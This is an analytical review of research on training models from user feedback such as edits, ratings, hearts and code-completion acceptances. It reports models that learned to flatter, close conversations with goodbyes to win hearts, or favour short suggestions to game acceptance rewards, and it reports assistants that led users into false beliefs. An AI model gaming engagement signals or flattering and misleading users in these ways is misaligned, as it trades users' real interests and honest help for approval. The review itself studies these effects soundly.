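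For comparison, Tucker and colleagues trained the same model on the expert's choices between two of the model's own outputs. GPT-4 judged each trained model's texts against the original model's. The model trained on minimal improvements won 67% of the comparisons on summaries and 59% on a general assistant task, while the model trained on choices won 56% and 54%. A choice can only show which of two of the model's own outputs is better, whereas an improved version may contain something the model would rarely write.

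However, the minimal improvements behind these win rates were new texts by a more capable writer, not edits, so they resemble what happens when a user discards the draft and starts again. For the rewritten endings, Tucker and colleagues report that the model's score rose, but they don't compare the result with choices.

They also tested what happens when the "improved" version is worse than the draft. By the end of training, this was true of more than 35% of the pairs on summaries and more than 45% on the assistant task, yet the win rates barely changed. The simulated errors were often small, because whenever the expert failed to beat the draft, the simulation returned its best failed attempt. People's errors may be larger, and some, such as a bias towards deleting, are systematic, so the result may not hold for real edits.

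### People tire, hurry and give up

These simulated editors all read every draft to the end, keep the preference in mind, and edit the two-hundredth draft as carefully as the first. They never abandon a draft to write their own.

Misra and colleagues' weak user most resembles a busy person, but it ignores preferences at random. A preference it misses in one edit will show up in a later one, so the log eventually contains all of them. Someone short of time is more likely to skip the same fix every time, usually the one that takes longest, and then the preference behind it never appears in the log.

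The researchers gave the simulated users only one reason to edit, the preference, so the assistants faced few or no ungrounded edits like Sam's change of day. The experiments show that a learner can recover a good part of a preference from edits that express it, but they don't show how many real edits express one. Misra and colleagues list a study with human users as future work.

### Correcting translations or marking them

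Researchers in machine translation have studied human corrections, which they call *post-editing*, for much longer. Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, asked whether correcting a translation teaches a model more than marking the wrong words. They paid ten people, mostly students of translation or interpreting, €100 each to work on English-to-German machine translations of TED talks. Each person corrected 100 sentences, marked the errors in another 100, and chose between the two methods for a further 100.

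Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, or 42 seconds more on average. Everyone corrected first and marked second, so practice may explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained the translation model on roughly 1,000 corrected sentences and, separately, on roughly 1,000 marked ones. For the marked sentences, training made the unmarked words more probable and the marked ones less probable. Both kinds of feedback raised the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 23.9 to 24.6. Three bilingual judges compared the old and new translations wherever the two differed. They preferred the new one in 49% of cases after training on corrections and in 43% after training on markings. But training on a fifth of the corrections, which took about as long to collect as all the markings, raised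 BLEU only to 24.1.

The replacement words in an edit show what the user wanted instead, but they added little here. When Kreutzer and colleagues reduced each correction to a single score for the sentence, based on the share of words changed, the model did just as well.

That seems to count against the claim that edits are valuable for their counterfactual content, but the test was crude. Even random markings raised BLEU to 24.1, which suggests that some of the gain came from training on TED talks rather than from human judgement. Kreutzer and colleagues also suspect that comparing output with a reference translation hides differences, because it penalises good translations that use other words.

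The result fits Sam's email, though. If Sam had marked "I am sorry, but" as unwanted, the developer would have learned as much as from Sam deleting it. Only the edit contains the word "Friday", but no model could have learned to predict Friday from the request. The replacement text matters more when the user wants something the model wouldn't produce by itself, such as a company's preferred name for a product.

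Marking where the errors are also helps more recent systems. In the pilot study *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024), a language model prompted to check its own translations labelled them correct and left them unchanged. When the prompt included human error markings, the model made twice as many edits to the marked words, and nearly 70% of these edits were correct.

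### Paid editors edit too much

When participants in Kreutzer and colleagues' study were asked to mark translations, they left 26% of the sentences unmarked. When asked to correct translations of similar quality, they left only 0.3% unchanged. GPT-4 behaved much the same way when Gao and colleagues simply asked it to edit. Some of the participants' changes were to translations that already read well and had the right meaning.

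The editors also missed real errors. The translation system had turned the name of a program, cadnano, into "Caboano", and the mistake remained after editing. Kreutzer and colleagues noticed such misses where a more obvious fault elsewhere in the sentence had drawn the editor's attention.

Corrections were nevertheless more consistent than markings. Kreutzer and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Agreement between different people on how much of a sentence was wrong was 0.54 for corrections and 0.20 for markings. When people saw the same sentence again, agreement with their own earlier work was 0.82 for corrections and 0.52 for markings. People who mark errors have to decide how bad a word must be to count as one, and they seem to decide differently from each other, and even from one time to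 the next.

Ordinary users like Sam aren't paid to edit their emails, so a developer can't use the habits of paid correctors to estimate how often or how heavily users will edit. If anything, users probably have the opposite bias and leave faults in.

### How reliable are ratings?

An edit gives the developer a comparison between two texts, and people often find comparing easier than rating. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested whether comparisons are also more reliable. Sixteen students rated translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose between pairs of the same translations.

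Agreement within each group was about equally low, with an alpha of 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. The students who made choices were somewhat more consistent with their own earlier answers (0.51, compared with 0.40 for the raters), but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance. The raters complained mainly about having to weigh one kind of error against another, while those making choices complained mainly about pairs that were too similar or equally bad.

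Ratings had an unexpected advantage over choices because they could be adjusted for how generous or strict each person was. Subtracting each person's average rating and rescaling for how widely their ratings varied raised agreement to 0.28. The adjusted ratings were also better training data. A translation system that started with a BLEU score of 27.0 reached 28.1 after learning from them and 27.8 after learning from choices. A chat company can rarely make the same adjustment, because someone who has given a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down in six months has too few ratings to average.

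In an earlier trial, a translation system failed to learn from 148,000 star ratings that shoppers on an e-commerce site had given to about 70,000 translated product titles. Simulated ratings did work in the same setting, so in the rating study Kreutzer and colleagues blame unreliable ratings rather than the training method. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites this trial as evidence that noise in real users' feedback can prevent learning altogether. The students rated only 800 translations, but they had agreed to rate carefully, and the researchers averaged several students' ratings of each translation.

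The researchers in the e-commerce trial instead used feedback from shoppers' searches, which people make for their own purposes. This is a reason to learn from what people do, though not specifically from their edits.

### Time, keystrokes and thought

Edit distance is meant to be a rough measure of the user's effort. *Time Is Effort* (Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues, 2025) explains that research on post-editing divides effort into three parts. Technical effort is the number of edits. Cognitive effort is the thinking needed to find a problem and decide what to do about it. Temporal effort is the total time, which includes the other two. The three often don't rise and fall together, so a developer who only counts changed words can misjudge how much effort the user spent.

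People spend time on text they don't change. Vadehra and colleagues timed eight professional editors on thousands of English sentences, some of which grammar software had already corrected. Deciding whether a sentence needed correcting was among the factors that most affected how long they took. *Neural Machine Translation Quality and Post-Editing Performance* (2021) finds that most of the differences in total editing time had already appeared before the first edit. Across all the translation systems in that study, each extra point of BLEU, a measure of translation quality, went with 0.044 more seconds of editing time per word.

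Many keystrokes also leave no trace in the finished text. In *Assessing Post-editing Effort in the English-Hindi Direction* (2021), translators pressed 0.54 keys per character of the original when they corrected a machine translation and 1.33 when they translated from scratch. But over half of the keys they pressed while correcting only moved the cursor or deleted something. Edit distance compares the first version with the last, so it misses cursor movements and anything the editor typed and then removed.

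Editors also differ a great deal from one another. *Improving CAT Tools in the Translation Workflow* (2019) reports a correlation of just 0.10 between the number of edits and the time they took, and attributes this partly to differences between translators. In *QE4PE* (2025), a statistical model accounted for 93% of the variation in editing time when it included who the translator was and which passage they were editing, but only 41% without that information. Edits also depend on what people think editing involves. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators had an average edit rate of 8, while the rate for language-technology experts was more than ten points higher. The paper suggests that this is because translators follow established post-editing guidelines. A developer who compared the two groups' logs might conclude that the experts had received much worse translations.

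*Translator2Vec* (2019) cites earlier work that recommends editing time over edit rate as a measure of mental effort, but time is also an imperfect measure because a slow edit may come from a difficult draft, a slow typist or a phone call.

Sam's email shows the same mismatch. Deleting the four-word apology took a moment. Changing "Thursday" to "Friday" counts as a single edit, but Sam may have spent two minutes looking through a calendar before making it. A model trained to minimise edit distance gets no reward for saving Sam those two minutes.

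### When an edit costs nothing extra

In the translation experiment, correcting took five times as long as marking, a difference of 42 seconds, so a marking took roughly 10 seconds and a correction roughly 50. Sam's change of day took no extra time, because Sam had to make it anyway. Suppose that users would have made a share s of their corrections anyway. Each correction then adds an average of 50(1 − s) seconds of work, which is less than the 10 seconds for a marking only if s is above 0.8. The share is zero for the paid correctors, who had no use for the translations, and close to 1 for someone fixing an email before sending it. If a company encourages users to edit more in order to "teach" the assistant, s falls, and the company is asking for unpaid annotation.

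People care about more than how much they earn. When participants in Kreutzer and colleagues' study could choose, they marked 62% of the sentences instead of correcting them. Yet 60% of the participants said they generally preferred correcting, even though marking would have earned them more per hour.

Many chat answers give users no reason to edit them. A person who asks why their bread didn't rise reads the answer and goes back to the kitchen. Even if the explanation was bad, correcting it would be extra work for them. A thumbs-down takes one click and can still record that the answer was poor.

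## How often chat users rate answers, and what their ratings favour

Few chat users rate answers. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) counted the ratings in Cider Chat, a coding assistant in the editor that Google's programmers use at work. They randomly sampled 372 people who had each sent it more than ten requests over nine weeks in spring 2025. In about 6,300 conversations, with about 36,000 turns, these people rated about 200 answers, or 0.6% of turns. The ratings fell in about 120 conversations (2%), so at most about 120 of the 372 people rated anything, even though the sample left out the less active half of users.

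Ratings are also rare in a mainstream Chinese consumer assistant, whose logs Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied for *UXBench*. In a random sample of 400,000 turns, likes and dislikes were far rarer than other actions, such as sharing an answer. In 40,000 conversations there were 65 dislikes, about one for every 600 conversations. The users had volunteered their logs to help improve the service, so one might have expected them to rate answers more often than most users.

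The 0.16% and 0.6% figures have different denominators. Per conversation, the Google programmers gave ratings about twelve times as often as the Chinese users gave dislikes, but the Google figure includes both thumbs up and thumbs down.

The scarcity of ratings matters less to a big company than to anyone trying to learn what one person wants. At Cider Chat's rate, a service that gives ten million answers a day would collect more than 50,000 ratings a day. But the programmers averaged about one rating for every two people in nine weeks, far too few to learn that a particular person dislikes apologies. A code editor, by comparison, can log an outcome for every suggestion it shows.

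### Why people don't rate

Nam and colleagues say users rarely rate answers because they lack the motivation to interrupt their work. Hong and colleagues similarly say that rating an answer contributes almost nothing to finishing the task and brings the user little immediate benefit.

Poor design probably plays a part too. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026) catalogued the feedback forms of 32 AI products and asked 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to assess a selection of them. Common problems were hard-to-find buttons, unclear wording, and little attention to what users would gain by responding. The paper also cites an analysis of survey results on ChatGPT's feedback buttons, which concluded that the design encourages quick verdicts on performance and discourages discussion among users. Users with broader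 concerns may not think to raise them through the thumbs buttons.

### Who rates

A low rating rate would do little harm if the raters were a random sample of users. To see what happens when they aren't, let s be the share of answers that please the user, a the chance that a pleased user presses thumbs-up, and b the chance that a displeased one presses thumbs-down. The share of ratings that are positive is then

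sa / [sa + (1 − s)b].

If 90% of answers please users, but pleased users rate only 0.3% of the time and displeased users rate 3% of the time, only about 47% of the ratings will be positive. Collecting a hundred times as many ratings would reduce the margin of error but leave the share at about 47%.

As long as a and b stay the same, this biased figure rises whenever s rises, so a developer could still use it to compare two versions of a model. But if the most impatient users leave and b falls to 1.5%, the positive share rises to 64% even though the answers are no better.

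In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They caution that these users chose to rate, so their conversations differ from ordinary traffic and may over-represent problematic ones. Over the year, a growing share of the rated conversations showed signs that the user was vulnerable, for example in a personal crisis. The researchers could not tell whether users had become more vulnerable, had grown more willing to talk about it, or were a different group of raters. They point out that as models improve, fewer people may rate an answer because of a basic mistake, so other kinds of conversation would make up more of the sample.

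### What prompts a thumb

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the models behind the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users can react to a message with a thumbs-up emoji, and Meta trained a separate model to predict, from the conversation and the latest reply, whether the user would do so. A model like this can score any reply, even one that no user has seen, and a developer could use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning.

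Nie and colleagues found four problems with that plan, including the timing of ratings. Users often gave no thumbs-up when the model asked a clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictor scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. In Sam's case, "Which day would suit you?" would have prevented the mistake in the email, but Sam would probably have given any thumbs-up to the finished draft.

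Users also tended to press thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model was thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor learned to give pleasantries high scores.

The balance of positive and negative reactions also varied widely with the type of use, for instance between romantic role-play and image generation. If, hypothetically, 90% of reactions in role-play are positive and 60% in image generation, a predictor can do fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without learning which of two replies to the same message is better.

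Finally, the predictor put too much weight on how happy the user had seemed in earlier turns. A user in a good mood may approve of a mediocre reply, and the developer would then reward the model for the user's mood rather than the quality of the reply.

Used as a reward, a predictor of thumbs ratings would push the model towards flattery and premature long answers. Meta had already had trouble with another reward model. In one version of its chat model, the main reward model scored the new replies above the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, but in a live test a measure of how deeply people engaged fell by 2.9%. That reward model was based mainly on hired annotators' preferences, so the failure is weak evidence about thumbs ratings in particular, but it made Meta wary of optimising hard against any learned score.

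The company therefore used predicted thumbs ratings only as an additional score for ranking several candidate replies to the same message, then fine-tuned the model on good candidates. A biased score can do less damage here because it only affects which replies are chosen from those that existing models have written.

Nie and colleagues observed the four biases in chats with fictional characters and give no figures for them. A thumbs-up emoji in a messaging app may mean "okay" or "bye", as it often does between friends. Programmers rating a coding assistant may have different habits. Users also don't always reward length. In *UXBench*, verbosity was the most common fault in cases with negative feedback, and answers in one test set averaged 836 characters when feedback was negative and 748 when it was positive. The two sets of findings could both be true if people dislike padding but rarely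 think to reward a question.

### Training a model to earn hearts

Another Meta team did use reactions as a direct reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta AI, the company's general assistant, where users can press and hold a reply and choose a heart. About 0.1% of replies receive one. The team chose hearts partly because, of the reactions they compared, hearts were most positively associated with new users still being active in their second week.

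They trained a model to predict hearts from a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart. They treated replies without a heart as negative examples, which is crude because even satisfied users almost never leave one.

The team then trained three versions of the assistant with rewards for helpfulness, safety and the predicted heart, varying only the weight of the predicted heart. In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users. The helpfulness column gives the average score from a model trained on annotators' preferences.

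| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (baseline) | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The reward led users to give 28% more hearts, but hearts are so rare that this comes to about 280 extra per million replies. The assistant would also have said "bye" about 21,000 more times over the same million replies.

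The goodbyes came from the training data, in which replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have a heart. People often left a heart to end a conversation warmly, so the assistant learned to end conversations. It sometimes answered a greeting with a goodbye, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This fits the timing and ending biases that Nie and colleagues describe, but this study has numbers and a control group.

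Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the average score from Han and colleagues' predictor correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts when each version went live. But the predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the team concluded that it was useful mainly for judging tone.

A large number of one-bit labels, such as hearts, can teach a reward model nearly as much as comparisons between answers, provided that the labels reflect the quality of the answer. Han and colleagues tested the format separately, using a public dataset in which annotators had chosen between two answers. They kept one answer from each pair at random and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only about 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on full pairs, and the gap shrank as the data grew. Those labels reflected quality,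 but a heart given to say goodbye does not, and a larger dataset would also contain more of those hearts.

According to Frik and colleagues' summary of OpenAI's account, thumbs data fed into only one of several factors behind GPT-4o's flattery after its April 2025 update, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from that data. Meta's experiment is better evidence that optimising for users' reactions can make a model more flattering, because the versions differed only in the weight given to hearts.

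### Approval at the time

Some answers that people rate highly may be bad for them. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with "disempowerment potential", meaning that the assistant might lead the user into false beliefs, make their moral judgements for them, or take over personal decisions. Among rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did those in which the user had apparently come to believe something false. The share was well below average where the user had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, probably because many of these users had already expressed regret.

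The ratings apply to whole conversations, so they do not prove that users liked the harmful part. Sharma and colleagues note that they also cannot know how the same people would have rated different answers.

Acceptances would not necessarily have been a better measure than ratings. Some users in the study sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written for them, and later said things like "it wasn't me". A log of acceptances would have recorded those messages as successes. An edit might have shown a user's doubts, but only if the user had noticed them before sending the message.

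### Complaints in words

Chat users who ignore the rating buttons may still say what they think. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the sentiment of each message that followed one of Cider Chat's answers. About 7% of all turns were negative and 1% positive, a combined rate more than 13 times that of thumbs ratings. When two of the researchers checked samples by hand, they agreed with 85% of the negative labels, 69% of the positive ones and 75% of the neutral ones. The last figure suggests that the classifier missed a lot of sentiment. If a quarter of all neutral turns contained sentiment, the classifier would have missed it in about 19% of all turns, more than twice the share in which it found any.

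Measuring sentiment misses many corrections because they are polite. In the 40,000 Chinese conversations with 65 dislikes, Hong and colleagues also identified 10,337 repeated requests, 4,773 rephrased ones and 199 outright complaints. Some users may have repeated a request for reasons other than dissatisfaction, such as wanting a second version of an answer that was fine.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, used an even broader definition of feedback. They counted praise, rephrasing, pointing out an error, correcting it, and asking for something the answer had left out, such as a label on a chart's axis. In 34 conversations from WildChat, a collection of logs from people who used a free chatbot in exchange for sharing their data, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback, and later messages contained it even more often. All of these conversations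 continued after the first answer, so the sample excludes people who got what they needed straight away and left.

Finding such feedback automatically is harder. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to label every follow-up message in their WildChat sample and in 74 conversations from a site where visitors test chatbots. Only 36% of the messages that contained feedback were flagged, and 61% of the flagged messages contained feedback. By the researchers' counts, 271 of the 327 follow-up messages contained feedback, so a program that flagged every message would have done better on both measures. Newer models may well be more accurate.

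A developer could instead ask a model to predict from the answer how the user reacted. Hong and colleagues tried this with 26 models, and all of them predicted a good reaction too often. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of them, recognised 89% of the answers that users received well but only 62% of those they did not. A model that the team trained on real feedback recognised 72% of the poorly received answers.

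Complaints also tend to go unresolved. Hong and colleagues found that more than 83% of conversations in a sample of 2,000 stopped right after the assistant responded badly to the complaint. The log then shows what the user objected to but no version the user was content with, whereas Sam's edits produced an email Sam was willing to send.

### Learning from a complaint

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps in training. They collected answers that users had complained about and used GPT-4o-mini to write two sets of replacements, one from the original request alone and one from the request and the complaint. They fine-tuned two small models on each set, with data from both chat collections, which gave four comparisons.

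On MT-Bench, a test of 80 mostly short questions, using the complaint raised the score in three of the four comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it lowered the score in all four, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess what users leave unsaid may follow clear instructions less closely.

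Another of their results supports this. They had a reward model compare the two kinds of replacement for the conversations from the testing site. The version that used the complaint won 19% of the time when the model was given only the original request, and 48% when it was also given the complaint. A complaint often adds information missing from the first request, so an answer that uses it can look wrong to anyone who hasn't read the complaint. If Sam had typed "make it Friday" instead of making the edit, that message would have been just as ungrounded.

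## Acceptance data and randomised trials in code editors

Code editors produce plenty of feedback. Cursor's assistant, Tab, predicts the programmer's next change whenever they type a character or move the cursor, and in September 2025 it was handling over 400 million requests a day. Not every request leads to a suggestion, but the log of outcomes still grows quickly. It is harder to say what these outcomes measure. Companies have run randomised trials that help to answer this, because they can vary the model or the interface and see which outcomes change.

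### Training on the Tab key

Jain explains how Cursor uses acceptances as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model varies its responses a little, so that Cursor can see which variations users accept. The calculation that updates the model works only for suggestions from its current version, so Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect fresh reactions before the next update. Each cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

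In Jain's simplified example, showing a suggestion with acceptance probability p gives an average reward of p − 0.25, and showing nothing gives 0. An obvious completion that users accept 90% of the time gets an average reward of 0.65, while a more valuable suggestion that they accept 30% of the time gets 0.05, because the reward does not depend on how much a suggestion helps. Cursor's real reward also accounts for size, which may correct some of this, but Jain does not give the formula.

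Over many suggestions, the simplified reward adds up to the number accepted minus a quarter of the number shown. A model can therefore raise its total by making more suggestions that people accept, or just by showing fewer that they don't accept.

The new Tab model seems to have done mostly the latter. It made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous model, with a 28% higher accept rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of requests stayed the same, total acceptances barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For example, if the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 25, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 25. The number they didn't accept would fall from 75 to about 54.

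That is an improvement if unwanted suggestions distract people, as Jain argues. But it doesn't show that the accepted suggestions became more useful, and a separate filter could have produced the same figures. Jain cites a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot that found such a filter. The filter computed a score from eleven facts, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%.

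### How much time a suggestion saves

Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, start from the programmer's time instead. Reading a suggestion takes time v, and waiting for it takes time l. If the programmer accepts it, they may spend time e editing it. If they reject it, they spend time w writing the code themselves. Assuming that a rejected suggestion makes no difference to w, showing a suggestion saves on average

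p(w − e) − v − l.

This is positive when p is greater than (v + l)/(w − e), so the right threshold differs from one suggestion to the next.

Two suggestions with invented times and no waiting illustrate the difference. An obvious completion would take 2 seconds to type and half a second to read, and needs no editing. If users accept it 90% of the time (p = 0.9), it saves 1.3 seconds on average. A more valuable one would take 120 seconds to write, 10 to read and 40 to edit. If users accept it 30% of the time, it saves 14 seconds on average, about eleven times as much. Even at 20% it would save 6 seconds, yet a model trained with Jain's simplified reward would not show it.

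Mozannar and colleagues wanted to use this formula directly, but they couldn't estimate the times. Their best attempt to predict reading time explained only 13% of the variation. They predicted acceptance instead, which is easy to observe and, other things being equal, rises with the time saved. They also point out that the formula leaves out the benefit of a rejected suggestion that helped, for example by showing the programmer an approach they then wrote in their own way.

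Acceptance also depends on what the programmer is doing at the time. In an earlier study by the same team, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing around each of 1,096 suggestions, choosing from twelve activities such as thinking about their code or reading documentation. A model that predicted acceptances from the log alone was right 62% of the time, compared with 84% when it also had the labels. Some of the gain may come from hindsight, since the programmers knew what they had decided when they chose the labels. But if even half of it is real, acceptance depends a good deal on when a suggestion arrives, not just on what the programmer thinks of it.

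### Why short suggestions do well

Suppose a model can write five lines of code, and each line independently has a 90% chance of being what the programmer wants. The chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If users accept only code that is entirely right, Jain's simplified reward for offering the whole block at once is 0.34. Offering the same code one line at a time gives a reward of 0.65 per line, or 3.25 in total, but the programmer has to read and accept five suggestions instead of one.

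Mozannar and colleagues tested whether a learned acceptance score has this bias. They trained a model to predict acceptances from the existing code and the suggestion, then applied it to 164 short Python problems with known solutions. For each problem, the candidate suggestions were the first token of the correct solution, the first two tokens, and so on up to the complete solution. No candidate therefore contained an error, and the complete solution was the most useful.

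The acceptance model often scored short pieces of code highest. When the programmer had already written one or more lines of the solution, the highest-scoring suggestion covered no more than the first fifth of the remaining code for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token. This bias did not appear when the file contained only a description of the task. The highest-scoring lengths were then spread almost evenly from very short to complete. Mozannar and colleagues add that the model was trained only on suggestions Copilot had selected for display, and if many of those were short, the training data may have caused part of the bias.

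Writing assistants could go wrong in the same way. If an assistant offered to finish Sam's greeting after "Hi Pri", Sam would accept nearly every time. The suggestion would save only three keystrokes, but its acceptance rate would be higher than that of any full draft of the email.

### Hiding suggestions

Filtering suggestions raises the acceptance rate without changing the model, but it usually hides some that people would have used. Mozannar and colleagues estimated this loss from two weeks of Copilot logs, in which 535 Microsoft programmers saw 168,807 suggestions and accepted about a fifth. A cautious filter could have hidden 25% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 95% of those. A stricter filter could have hidden 53%, of which they had rejected 91%.

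The stricter filter seems nearly as accurate, but it would have hidden far more suggestions that users accepted. Out of every 100 suggestions in the test data, users accepted 22.5. The filter would have hidden 53 suggestions, including 4.6 that users accepted, which is a fifth of all acceptances. The acceptance rate would still have risen to 38%, because 17.9 acceptances would remain among 47 suggestions. (Mozannar and colleagues give 45.6% and say that it is probably too high. Their formula subtracts 4.6% of the accepted suggestions, when it should subtract 4.6% of all the suggestions shown.) A company that looked only at the acceptance rate would have seen a large improvement and missed the lost acceptances.

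JetBrains, which makes code editors, tested such filters on live users. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (De Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports trials in three programming languages, with 157 to 278 users each. The filters raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, but the share of code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. None of these falls was statistically significant, which is unsurprising in such small trials, but the share fell in all three languages and in the team's tests on past logs. De Moor and colleagues accept the lower share as a tradeoff of filtering.

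They also tested a model that decides whether to generate a suggestion, with about 3,500 users. They had set it to block around 20% of requests, but suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. They attribute this to people behaving differently when they see fewer suggestions, which creates new occasions for a suggestion. An estimate from past logs, such as Mozannar and colleagues', can't account for this, because the programmers in the logs were reacting to the suggestions they saw.

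Filters also bias acceptance data. Users can't accept a suggestion that a filter has hidden, so researchers can't learn from the log when a filter hid a good one. JetBrains has to switch off its existing filters to collect unbiased data for new ones, and does so sparingly because users notice the difference.

### One model, different interfaces

Announcements about Copilot have long featured the acceptance rate. GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* (2023) reported a 6% relative increase from an improved model and a new filter together, so readers can't tell how much the model contributed. GitHub's *The road to better completions* (2025) reported a 20% increase in characters that users accepted and kept, followed by a 12% higher acceptance rate.

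*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Gong, Liggett and colleagues at Microsoft, gives a much fuller account. It describes a series of trials in VS Code in which Microsoft randomly assigned users to different versions of Copilot, usually for one or two weeks. The team was replacing several specialised models with a single one that can complete code at the cursor and propose changes elsewhere in the file.

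The study counted the suggestions each user accepted, dismissed and ignored, and measured how many suggested characters remained after 30 seconds and five minutes. The table gives the average change per user in five comparisons. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

| What changed | Accepted | Dismissed | Ignored | Characters retained at 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface stops repeating ignored suggestions | −1.5% | −22.4%* | −5.8%* | +1.4% |
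| Interface stops displaying suggestions gradually | −10.2%* | +1.9% | −5.6%* | −1.3% |
| Suggestions appear about 11% later | −7.9%* | −4.5% | −8.8%* | −2.7% |
| New model, existing interface | +2.9% | +12.2%* | +9.3%* | −13.3%* |
| New model, new interface | +4.4% | −10.1%* | +5.6% | −3.3% |

In the first three rows, everyone had the same model. The editor had previously kept a suggestion after the programmer typed past it, and sometimes showed it again in another form. When Microsoft stopped this, users dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions, while acceptances and retained characters hardly changed. Evidently, many of the earlier dismissals were reactions to seeing the same suggestion twice. Training a model on those dismissals would have penalised it for a fault in the editor.

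Copilot normally shows the beginning of a suggestion as soon as it is ready and adds the rest as it arrives. With this gradual display turned off, users accepted 10.2% fewer suggestions. They also saw 6.5% fewer, which accounts for over half of the fall. Retained characters fell by 1.3%, well within the margin of error. One possible explanation is that gradual display leads people to accept similar code in more and smaller pieces, but the trial can't confirm this.

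The delay in the third row arose when Microsoft went back to an older way of guessing how each response would begin, a technique used to speed up the model. Acceptances fell by 7.9%, but the responses also became about 13% shorter, so the delay may not be the only cause. In a separate trial, Microsoft made suggestions appear 9% sooner by removing a short pause, and acceptances did not rise. That trial had a margin of error of 12 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out an effect of speed.

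Copilot's trials are more convincing than most company announcements because they include a control group and results that the team did not want. But each trial has twelve measures, so some differences could look significant by chance. If we require a p-value below 0.05/12, or about 0.004, three results remain significant: the fall in dismissals from ending repeats, the fall in acceptances without gradual display, and the fall in retained characters with the new model. The changes in dismissals in the last two rows are no longer significant. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this for the last row, and add that they tested 24 versions of the model and reported fully on the winners, which can make the effects look larger than they are.

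### Accepted but not kept

The fourth row compares acceptances with how much of the accepted text users kept. With the existing interface, the new model had slightly more acceptances per user than the models it replaced, though the true change could have been anywhere from a 5% fall to a 10% rise. On acceptances alone, it would have seemed ready for release. However, users had kept 13.3% fewer of the characters they had accepted after 30 seconds, and 11.6% fewer after five minutes. Taken at face value, each acceptance led to about 16% less retained text.

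In an earlier trial, Gong and colleagues replaced Copilot's separate completion model with a unified model that had no completion training. Acceptances fell by 22% and retained characters by 19%. The two measures agreed, so acceptance can detect a large loss of quality. It was less useful for finding the problems that remained after further training.

The team suspected that the suggestions were too short or incomplete. A programmer might accept the promising start of a function, then rewrite or delete it because the rest was missing. To correct this, they had a language model expand 908 short examples into complete ones and used the expanded versions heavily in training. They also gave no reward to incomplete suggestions, such as a test that didn't check anything. The average insertion grew from 38 to 59 characters in offline tests. But several later versions still had significant falls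 in retained characters, so incompleteness was probably not the whole problem.

Counting retained characters can favour longer suggestions, because the total can rise even if users keep the same share of what they accept. A model could improve its score by writing 40 characters where 20 would do, if users don't shorten them. A lower count is also ambiguous, since it can mean that users accepted less text or that they accepted as much and deleted some of it. In the model-only trial, the fall in retained characters was no larger after five minutes than after 30 seconds, which suggests that the text was shorter to begin with or that users deleted some of it almost immediately, not that they found faults in it later.

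With the new interface, the same model no longer produced a significant fall in retained characters. The interface can't easily explain all of the recovery, because when Microsoft tested the four interface changes separately, their effects on retained characters were small and added up to about 6%, roughly half the difference between the two trials. The trials ran at different times with different users, so some of the rest may be due to chance.

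### Ignoring and dismissing

Counting ignored and dismissed Copilot suggestions separately proved useful because the two counts often changed differently. A programmer who dismisses a suggestion has at least noticed it, whereas one who ignores it may have been typing too fast to read it. Showing suggestions more often can increase acceptances but also interrupt people more, and a count of acceptances would not measure the interruptions. Gong and colleagues therefore judge each model on several measures together.

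Dismissal rates also varied with how suggestions were displayed. Before the change to the new model and interface, users dismissed 2.4% of suggestions shown as dimmed text and 6.9% of those shown in other ways, such as a proposed rewrite beside the existing code. Dimmed text is less intrusive, which may partly explain the gap, but the two groups also contained different kinds of code.

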